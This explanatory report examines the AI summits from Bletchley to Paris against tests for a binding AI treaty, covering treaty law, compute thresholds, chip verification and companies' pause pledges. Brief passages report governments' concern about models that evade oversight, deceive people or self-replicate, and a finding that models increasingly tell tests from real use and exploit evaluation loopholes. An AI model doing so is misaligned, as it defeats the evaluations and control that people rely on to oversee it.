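# What the AI summits from Seoul to New Delhi show about the prospects for a binding AI treaty

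## What would a binding AI treaty require, and how does a summit differ from one?

Since November 2023, heads of government, ministers and technology executives have met every six to twelve months at international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The series began because governments worried about misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Four summits have taken place, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. Each of the four ended with a declaration, a joint political statement that creates no legal duty. None has led to a treaty, a written agreement between states that is binding under international law once in force.

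How much that matters depends on what one expects from AI. Some researchers believe AI could end in catastrophe unless states accept binding limits, meaning restrictions on developing or deploying AI that governments have a legal duty to keep and enforce. For them, the summits are the closest thing to evidence of whether governments would ever agree to such limits. That evidence is hard to interpret because writing law was not the summits' job.

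### How a summit works

An AI summit starts when a government offers to host it. The series has no charter, fixed membership or permanent office. The host picks the theme, decides whom to invite and runs the preparations, while other leaders send personal representatives, known as "sherpas", to work on the wording beforehand. Governments adopt the declaration by loose consensus, without a vote. Officials trim the draft until the governments that want to join can accept it, and a government that still objects doesn't endorse it.

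In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called this an improvised sequence of summits and urged governments to give it some structure. Their memo, from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative with input from organisers of the earlier summits, is mostly favourable to the series. The guest lists show how much freedom the host has. According to the memo, Britain invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park, Seoul kept the same group, and France then expected more than 90 countries in Paris.

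The subject matter also changes with the host. The table below lists the emphasis of each of the first four summits, as described in Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, and the official theme of the Geneva summit, from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

| Summit | Date | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Existential risk |
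| Seoul | May 2024 | Innovation and security |
| Paris | February 2025 | Economic and societal impact |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | Development and inclusion |
| Geneva | June 2027 (planned) | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

The loose format lets a host shape the summit around its own priorities, which gives it a reason to put political effort into the event, and heads of state attend. Velasco and colleagues credit the format with drawing voluntary safety commitments from companies in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, which no treaty body had managed. But the format also weakens continuity, since a topic central to one summit can become marginal at the next. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up eighteen months after the memo, found the same informal structures, host-driven agendas and ad hoc secretariat,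 although the series by then had hosts through 2028.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* uses "mandate" to mean the series' authority to take up certain issues and pursue certain goals, which governments may spell out or leave implicit. A negotiating mandate is narrower, an instruction from states to their delegates to come back with a legal text, and no AI summit has had one. In climate diplomacy, states first concluded the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which established the secretariat that now organises the yearly climate conferences. The AI summits began without a convention, and the memo describes building an institution from that starting point as a "reverse" path, which is easier at the outset but may be harder to negotiate later.

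### How a treaty works

Whether a document is legally binding depends on whether the states meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the example of the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong, which was a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration only set out aspirations. Some declarations also become binding later. Provisions of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have done so as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. A summit declaration could in principle become binding in the same way, but only if it contained a rule definite enough for states to follow.

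The leaders at an AI summit would also have the authority to sign a treaty if there were one to sign. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties between states, allows presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers to conclude a treaty by virtue of their office, without special papers.

Bringing a treaty into force can take much longer than the conference that adopts it, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties shows. The UN General Assembly called the conference through resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. Delegates met for two months in 1968 and six weeks in 1969, and adopted the text on 22 May 1969. It took more than ten years for enough states to commit themselves, and the convention entered into force on 27 January 1980. A treaty between two countries can go much faster, because the parties may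 agree that it takes effect on the last signature.

Adopting a treaty only fixes its wording. At a treaty conference, adoption by default takes a two-thirds vote, which is easier to reach than consensus, and a state that loses the vote can still stay out. States then sign the treaty. In most large treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms, but a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. With AI, that interim duty might matter early, for instance if a signatory rushed through an enormous training run before a ban took effect.

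A state gives its final consent to a treaty by ratifying it. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it will need. A state may also enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters a provision for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose. For example, a treaty that capped training runs could hardly allow reservations to the cap.

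Negotiators choose the conditions for a treaty's entry into force. They usually require a set number of ratifications, but according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, they can also require that a certain category of states be among them. An AI treaty could therefore take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, so that other countries would not have to restrict themselves while the two leaders kept racing. Once in force, the treaty binds its parties, and they may not use domestic law to justify failing to perform it. It creates no obligations for other states unless they consent.

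Delay would do more damage to an AI treaty than to treaties in most other fields. Proposals for AI treaties usually rest on a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that rate held for ten years, the same capability would take roughly one 59,000th of the computation, and a threshold fixed in the original text would miss almost everything it was meant to cover. Amending the threshold would not solve this quickly, because under the Vienna Convention's default rule an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. A workable AI treaty would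 probably have to let a smaller body adjust the threshold, and governments would have to accept in advance limits they had not yet seen.

The general law of treaties contains no inspection system, so verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance, has to come from the treaty itself or from the parties' own intelligence services. The Vienna Convention offers limited remedies for breach. After a material breach, the other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they agree unanimously. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, any one of them may suspend its own obligations. A limit on frontier AI seems to fit this second case, because one country training a dangerous model in secret would change every other country's position. The default penalty for cheating is therefore a return to the race, which might not deter a country that already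 has a head start. Sanctions or other stronger penalties would need separate agreement.

States that cannot agree on all of this at once sometimes begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties, creates institutions, and leaves specific limits to later protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is an example, and its Montreal Protocol followed in 1987.

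### Which plans need binding limits

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Plans for its arrival differ mostly over how much time people need to make it safe and who can supply that time. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranks four such plans. Plan A secures ten years for safety work through strong international cooperation, and it is the only plan that requires other states to agree to anything. Plan B gets one to three years from a lead secured by the US government, and Plan C uses the two to nine months by which a leading company might be ahead. Plan D has only a small team inside a company that mostly does not share the team's worries.

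Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to be lethal, want a halt that could last decades. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. If those estimates are right, a long halt has to be global and compulsory. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its makers offer as a recommendation, has a milder aim, postponing superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but it depends just as heavily on an agreement. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its linchpin, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" by both countries.

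Other strategies don't need a treaty. A government can license AI developers at home, build defences against AI-enabled attacks, or try to stay ahead while slowing its rivals. People who favour these strategies tend to think that the safety problem is easier, or that AI systems will do most of the safety research themselves in a short time. Scher and colleagues reply that the early systems may be neither capable nor trustworthy enough to do that work. No summit can resolve this disagreement about the technology, but the summits can offer evidence on whether the plans that need an agreement have any prospect of getting one.

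### Four tests

Four questions will serve to judge each summit, UN body and joint statement by the same standard.

1. Participation: are the United States and China in?
2. Limits: does the text limit anything?
3. Verification: can anyone check compliance?
4. Cost: does a breach have a price?

The participation test requires the United States and China to join because they have the most powerful AI systems. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called a global AI treaty "a distant dream" and judged any global agreement a non-starter without those two countries. Joining means endorsing the text of a declaration or ratifying a treaty, not just attending a summit. Their participation still wouldn't be enough, since other countries hold parts of the supply chain that a treaty would have to control. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines advanced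 chips require, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. That gives some middle powers, the states with influence on AI policy other than the United States and China, more leverage than their own AI industries would suggest.

The remaining questions follow the division in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) between an agreement's rules, the institution that penalises violations and the technical means of checking compliance. A text passes the limits test if it names something that a developer may not do, or may do only under certain conditions. The proposal by Scher and colleagues passes easily because it bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A promise to cooperate on safety does not pass. A voluntary pledge by companies might pass if it is specific enough, but it would usually fail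 the next test because it sets no penalty for violations.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching the chips in monitored facilities, tracking every new chip from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as dangerous training comes to need less hardware. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, while Scher and colleagues would forbid unmonitored clusters of more than 16 such chips. Sales records, informants and inspections would have to find the clusters between those two sizes. How well they could do so is uncertain, and the analysis leaves out the legal and political obstacles inspectors would face. A treaty text need not solve all these problems to pass the test, but it must give someone the right to inspect.

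The consequences of a violation are the hardest of the four to judge from a document. A treaty's economic sanctions won't deter a country as large as the United States or China if the other parties would not impose them, while a statement with no legal force can still embarrass a government that breaks it. A fair assessment therefore depends on what a violator would lose and who has committed to imposing that loss.

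Agreements with the same partial score are not always equivalent. A framework convention might begin with both powers as members but no limits, and so pass only the participation test, just as a declaration signed by both would. Unlike the declaration, the convention would create a legal duty, a standing institution and a procedure for adding limits later.

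## What did governments and companies agree at Bletchley and Seoul?

The first summit's declaration passes only the participation test. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. The UK government (2023), as host, announced a "world-first agreement". Six months later, in Seoul, governments issued two further statements and sixteen companies made promises. The Seoul texts are more specific, and the companies promised to stop work on a model in some circumstances, but China's government joined none of them.

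### The Bletchley Declaration

In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. People might misuse the models deliberately, or there might be "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what people wanted and prove hard to direct. The governments worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that the models' capabilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. The US and Chinese governments both signed the declaration, which recognises that a catastrophe is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

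The governments promised very little in response. They resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and to meet again in 2024. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country would develop its own policies, which could differ according to its circumstances and law. They said developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and contain dangerous capabilities. These commitments are so qualified that it is hard to think of anything a government could do that would clearly breach the declaration.

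The Bletchley Declaration contains the beginnings of a case for common rules. Governments agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and best addressed through cooperation. But they went no further towards shared rules than mentioning common principles and codes of conduct "where appropriate". In the same paragraph, they asked countries to consider proportionate, pro-innovation regulation, so the interest in opportunity that later summits put first was already present at Bletchley.

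Companies made one concrete promise at the summit, separate from the declaration, when four major developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's new AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

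### The two government texts from Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the leaders of the G7 members, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union issued the first Seoul text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and dropped the phrase "catastrophic harm". They supported the creation of AI safety institutes and, in an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), affirmed the importance of coordinating research. In the declaration, the leaders only "note" the promises that companies made at the summit.

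A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It describes loss of control in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks through a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were models that get round safeguards, deceive people, or copy and adapt themselves without human permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent highly autonomous models from being misaligned, and listed help with chemical or biological weapons as a severe risk.

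The ministers then planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". They also did not decide what would happen if a model crossed a threshold.

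These risk thresholds differ from the compute thresholds in most treaty proposals. Applying a risk threshold requires someone to judge what the model can do and whether its safeguards will hold. Capabilities and safeguards are closer to what governments care about than an amount of computation is, but they are much harder to check from outside.

China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministerial statement. Its absence from the declaration is not very surprising, because the signatories were the United States and its partners, and they pledged to promote "democratic values". Its absence from the ministerial statement is more significant, because most of the Bletchley countries signed again. Brazil and Ireland also dropped out, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. The ministers did not explain China's absence, so it would be a mistake to assume that China objected to the thresholds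 in particular.

### What the companies promised

The only Chinese name in the Seoul documents is that of a company, Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. It was one of sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea. The commitments built on an existing idea. Anthropic had published a similar policy of its own in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed within months.

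*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, contains the full procedure. A company begins by assessing a frontier model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose the thresholds, and gives specific examples. For instance, it might decide not to accept a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It should consult trusted outsiders about the thresholds, including its home government where appropriate, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.

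Next, the company explains how it will keep the risks below the thresholds. It might change how the model behaves, or tighten security around unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. It also monitors how close its models are to the thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risks below them, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory agreed to publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

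The companies' promise to stop is the closest thing to a limit on frontier AI in any text from the first two summits. It covers development as well as release, which matters for loss of control because a model that evades its developers' control could do harm before any customer uses it. But each company sets its own limit and decides for itself whether it has crossed it, and no outsider has a right to inspect. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies reserved the right to change their approach to any of them if they publicly explained why.

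### How the promises have fared

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, judged that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments by the deadline of 10 February 2025. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, uses the Midas Project's tracker and reports that four of the ten had partly complied and six had fallen short.

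The research group METR checked only whether a company had published a framework, and counted twelve that had in March 2025 (METR, 2025). Ten of them were among the original sixteen (Magic and Nvidia were not), the same number that the tracker rated as fully or partly compliant. The two counts therefore agree on which companies had done something and differ mainly in the standard a framework had to meet.

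By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI (the last two joined after Seoul). No Chinese signatory had published a framework. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert panel criticised Zhipu and other Chinese developers for leaving safety to government regulation. This might be less of a problem for a treaty than for voluntary pledges, because companies used to deferring to China's government would probably follow a limit it accepted.

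The promise to stop has fared worse than the promise to publish. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic (2026) explained that governments had moved slowly and that the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND study that found protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Semafor quoted an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

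Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had never been as firm as it looked. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or even a pause. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds a public risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because the risk reports and a new public roadmap of safety goals make the company more transparent. Losing the pledge troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as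 an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

By July 2026 the retreat had spread beyond Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had made restraint depend on what competitors do. The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the institute's index penalises open models, whose users can add whatever controls they need. But there is little to dispute on the central point, since Anthropic itself has explained why it changed its policy.

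It is less clear whether the companies have broken the Seoul commitments. A developer plainly breaks them if it goes ahead with a model when it cannot keep risk below its own threshold, but the text allows it to rewrite its policy beforehand and explain why.

California, New York and the European Union now legally require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic credits the voluntary frameworks with helping to shape those laws, as do Williams and Freund. The Future of Life Institute observed companies issuing fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. A voluntary practice can therefore lead to binding rules fairly quickly, at least within one jurisdiction and when the rule mainly requires disclosure, which burdens a company far less than stopping would.

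Anthropic's explanation offers some encouragement for a treaty, because the company wanted some assurance about its rivals and a treaty that passed the verification and cost tests would supply it. The failure of the pause pledges is therefore poor evidence against binding limits. If anything, it shows why people want them. But Anthropic also found its capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected, which matters for setting a treaty's thresholds. Its models did well on quick tests related to biological weapons, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a company with full access to its own models can't tell whether they have crossed a line, foreign inspectors would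 struggle too. This is a good argument for basing thresholds on computation, even though it is a crude measure.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley governments also wanted a shared account of the science. In a statement to Parliament, the British government described it as a "State of the Science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

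More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Its advisory panel has nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. China has a nominee although it did not endorse the Seoul texts, while the United States endorsed them but has no nominee. The panel gives only technical feedback to the writers, who have full control of the content and make no policy recommendations. A government can therefore support the project without accepting any particular rule.

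The second edition is narrower than the first, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on risks from frontier AI, such as loss of control, and leave the broader concerns to others, including a new UN scientific panel. The report has therefore stayed closer to the Bletchley agenda than the summits have.

Much of the second edition concerns what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to severe harm. The second edition also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This would be a serious problem for any treaty that relied on testing finished models, but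 less of a problem for one that monitored chips and training runs, because a model's behaviour in a test doesn't change how much computation went into it.

This shared science could help negotiators, but it does not commit anyone to negotiate. The editions give governments a common description of the danger, but each government can still decide that the danger is tolerable.

### Did this period point towards a treaty?

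The table applies the four tests to the agreements from both summits. It omits the International AI Safety Report because the report is an assessment and contains no requirements or recommendations.

| Text | Participation | Limits | Verification | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | United States and China | None | None | None specified |
| Seoul Declaration | United States only | None | None | None specified |
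| Seoul Ministerial Statement | United States only | None, but a plan to propose risk thresholds | None | None specified |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies from both countries, no governments | Yes, at thresholds each company sets | Companies report on themselves | Reputation |

The only penalty in the table is damage to a company's reputation, and it did not stop four of the leading developers from weakening their pledges to pause. They still received some of the best grades in the Future of Life Institute's index because the others did even less. When most competitors move in the same direction, no company stands out enough for its reputation to suffer much.

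These two summits can be read as hopeful signs for a treaty. The United States and China agreed at Bletchley that catastrophe was possible, scientists began to assemble the evidence, ministers planned common thresholds, and companies promised to stop at thresholds of their own. A framework convention might develop in a similar order. The company commitments include a clause under which thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements that a company's home government has joined, so they could have accommodated a limit that states later agreed on.

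No government asked for a treaty in any of these texts. The Bletchley agenda left policy to each country, and the Seoul ministers spoke of frameworks for managing risk "in our respective jurisdictions". When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments from companies, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Bengio welcomed the companies' promises but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Countries can adopt such measures without a treaty.

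The summits also produced no text that combined China's participation with limits on AI development, and a treaty would need both first. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which set no limits. It did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, which discussed risk thresholds, and only companies promised to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below such thresholds. Two summits are too few to prove that participation falls as the demands rise.

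Most of the early summits' progress towards a treaty was only apparent. Governments showed that they could agree on a description of the danger, which is useful and was by no means certain in 2023, but they left companies to set the limits. The exception was the ministers' plan for shared thresholds, the only work that could have given states a common limit to write into law. The ministers gave themselves less than nine months, until the Paris summit, to propose those thresholds.

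## Why did the Paris summit of 2025 turn to opportunity, and why did the US and UK refuse to sign?

The shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul did not appear at the next summit. France, which held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 with India as co-chair, wanted to attract investment and to discuss jobs, energy and access to AI. The final text contained almost nothing on severe risk and no safety rules, so a dislike of such rules does not explain why the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. The United States reportedly objected to its language on inclusion, the environment and multilateral cooperation, while the British government complained that it contained too little on governance and national security.

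### Why France changed the subject

Britain had called its event the AI Safety Summit, and France replaced "safety" with "action". Laura Caroli, an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, explained in *France’s AI Action Summit* that "action" meant the adoption of AI. A month before the summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, listed five tracks on the agenda: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was now part of the trust track. By Caroli's figures, Britain had capped attendance at 100 people, while France received more than 1,000 from over 100 countries.

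The wider agenda suited the French government, which was seeking investment in its AI industry. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, added €50 billion to the €150 billion that European companies and investors had pledged. Macron promoted France's plentiful nuclear electricity for data centres with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", adapted from Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill". In a background note just before the summit, the French president's office described a coalition of European companies that would prepare the ground for future international champions (Élysée, 2025).

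The moment also looked favourable because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that performed well at an apparently much lower cost. Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that Europeans briefly thought they too could compete, in an article reposted as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a harsher account in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes endless promotion of French start-ups, above all Mistral, whose co-founders include a former French digital minister.

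Many governments also had good reason, beyond commercial interest, to want a broader summit. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Paris audience that a few companies and countries held the power of AI while most developing nations were left "out in the cold", according to the UN text of his speech. A summit about the dangers of AI models had little to offer most of its thirty participating countries, because only two or three of them could build those models.

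The organisers also doubted that the most extreme risks were real. Transformer's *Leaked* reported before the event that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Banners in the main hall carried the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British defence institute RUSI.

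This attitude probably affected how the organisers treated the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition had come out only a week earlier, so the summit was an obvious place for governments to discuss it. But in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says the organisers relegated that discussion to a back room. Sessions on security threats and on the companies' safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city that the participating organisations had booked in a hurry. Campos and Touzet add that the official programme left out any follow-up on the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul.

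Ó hÉigeartaigh, Campos and Touzet all work on AI risk and had reason to be disappointed. But Caroli, who also covered the investment and European politics, likewise found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents. She described lively side events on loss of control that seemed to belong to a separate summit.

### What the statement contains

The summit produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which is separate from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. In the statement, governments set six priorities: wider access to AI; ethical, safe and trustworthy systems; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and closer international cooperation (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

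Their three new projects supported these priorities but would not restrict developers: a platform and incubator for public interest AI, which would help with data, computing power, training and audits; an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency; and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

The word "risks" occurs once in the statement, where governments promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of the information people receive. They did not mention loss of control, biological weapons, frontier models, the International AI Safety Report or the AI safety institutes. They agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and wrote that they "note" the voluntary commitments made there.

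The missing thresholds are better evidence of a retreat than the verb "noted." Governments had planned to deliver them in Paris, but they neither did so nor set a new date. A commentary from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, describes the verb as a diplomatic signal that falls just short of ignoring the commitments. That makes too much of one word, since the leaders at Seoul had also only "noted" the companies' promises.

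The number of countries involved can't fully explain the weak wording. Jessica Galissaire, a policy researcher, told Euronews (2025) that a text drafted by so many governments often ends in the "smallest common denominator". But most of the governments that had accepted the Bletchley wording on catastrophic harm also signed in Paris, so a host that wanted similar language could at least have proposed it. The draft of 30 January that Transformer obtained already lacked such language, and the final text is almost word for word the same as that draft.

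The text was settled well before the leaders arrived. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all 27 member states had approved endorsing it by the evening of 6 February. Any government that wanted changes after that would have had to reopen the agreed text.

Counts of the signatories vary because governments kept signing after the summit and some writers include two regional bodies. On 11 February, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries. The Canadian copy, released a day later, lists 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. By 13 February, Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two bodies.

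Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 are on the Canadian list. The six missing are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The list also includes 36 countries that had not signed at Bletchley, such as Cambodia and Senegal. China signed in Paris after signing neither government text at Seoul.

### The American refusal

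The US government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the evidence comes from other people's accounts of the talks. An official from a signatory country who was present told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had deterred the Americans. The Times, in an article reposted by Storyfa, reported that they opposed the phrase "inclusive and sustainable". According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Times also reported that Washington had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations.

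Most of these objections correspond to something in the statement. Its title includes "inclusive and sustainable", one of its six priorities is international cooperation, and the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI. The exception is existential risk, which the statement doesn't mention. France may have omitted it to please Washington, but Bouverot's remarks suggest that the organisers would have omitted it anyway.

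The refusal surprised few people who had followed the preparations. Transformer had doubted that the Trump administration would accept the draft's focus on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, and Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported on the first day that the United States was unlikely to sign. The Biden administration had endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but President Trump had returned to office three weeks before the summit. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute described the new policy to the Financial Times as a "180-degree turnaround". A declaration does little to hold a country to its commitments after a change of government, and a treaty would do somewhat more, though states can usually withdraw from treaties.

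Vice President JD Vance gave the fullest account of American policy in his speech on 11 February, although he never mentioned the statement. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations and unfairly favour the companies already in the lead. He said those companies are often the keenest on regulation, and urged governments to ask whether a proposed safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

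Vance then criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its data protection law, and warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on US technology companies. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported that he also warned against partnerships with "authoritarian regimes" while China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat yards away.

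Parts of Vance's speech were less hostile to international rules. He called for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, and towards the end he conceded that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". Some of his aims also overlapped with the statement his government would not sign. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, point out that the signatories also wanted to prevent market concentration and improve AI's effects on work. The three Oxford academics accept that regulation can protect incumbents, but doubt Vance's sincerity unless his administration also enforces competition law against the largest companies.

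The argument about incumbents is stronger against general AI regulation than against the limits that treaty advocates want. A small company can struggle to pay for the lawyers and compliance staff that general regulation requires, but a compute threshold would restrict enormous training runs that it can't afford anyway. Such a limit would mainly affect the leading companies, although a freeze might also preserve their lead.

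Vance's speech is worse news for a treaty than the missing American signature. The United States could have objected to the statement's wording on inclusion and still wanted a narrow agreement on dangerous models. But Vance presented AI as a technology in which the United States intended to stay ahead, and he treated holding back as a threat to the country's future. He also promised to stop adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities that threaten Americans, which would restrain rivals while the United States accepted no restraint itself.

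### The British refusal

The British government objected that the text was too weak. On the day of the refusal, a Downing Street official said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The official added that safety should be "baked into AI from the outset". A spokesman denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States.

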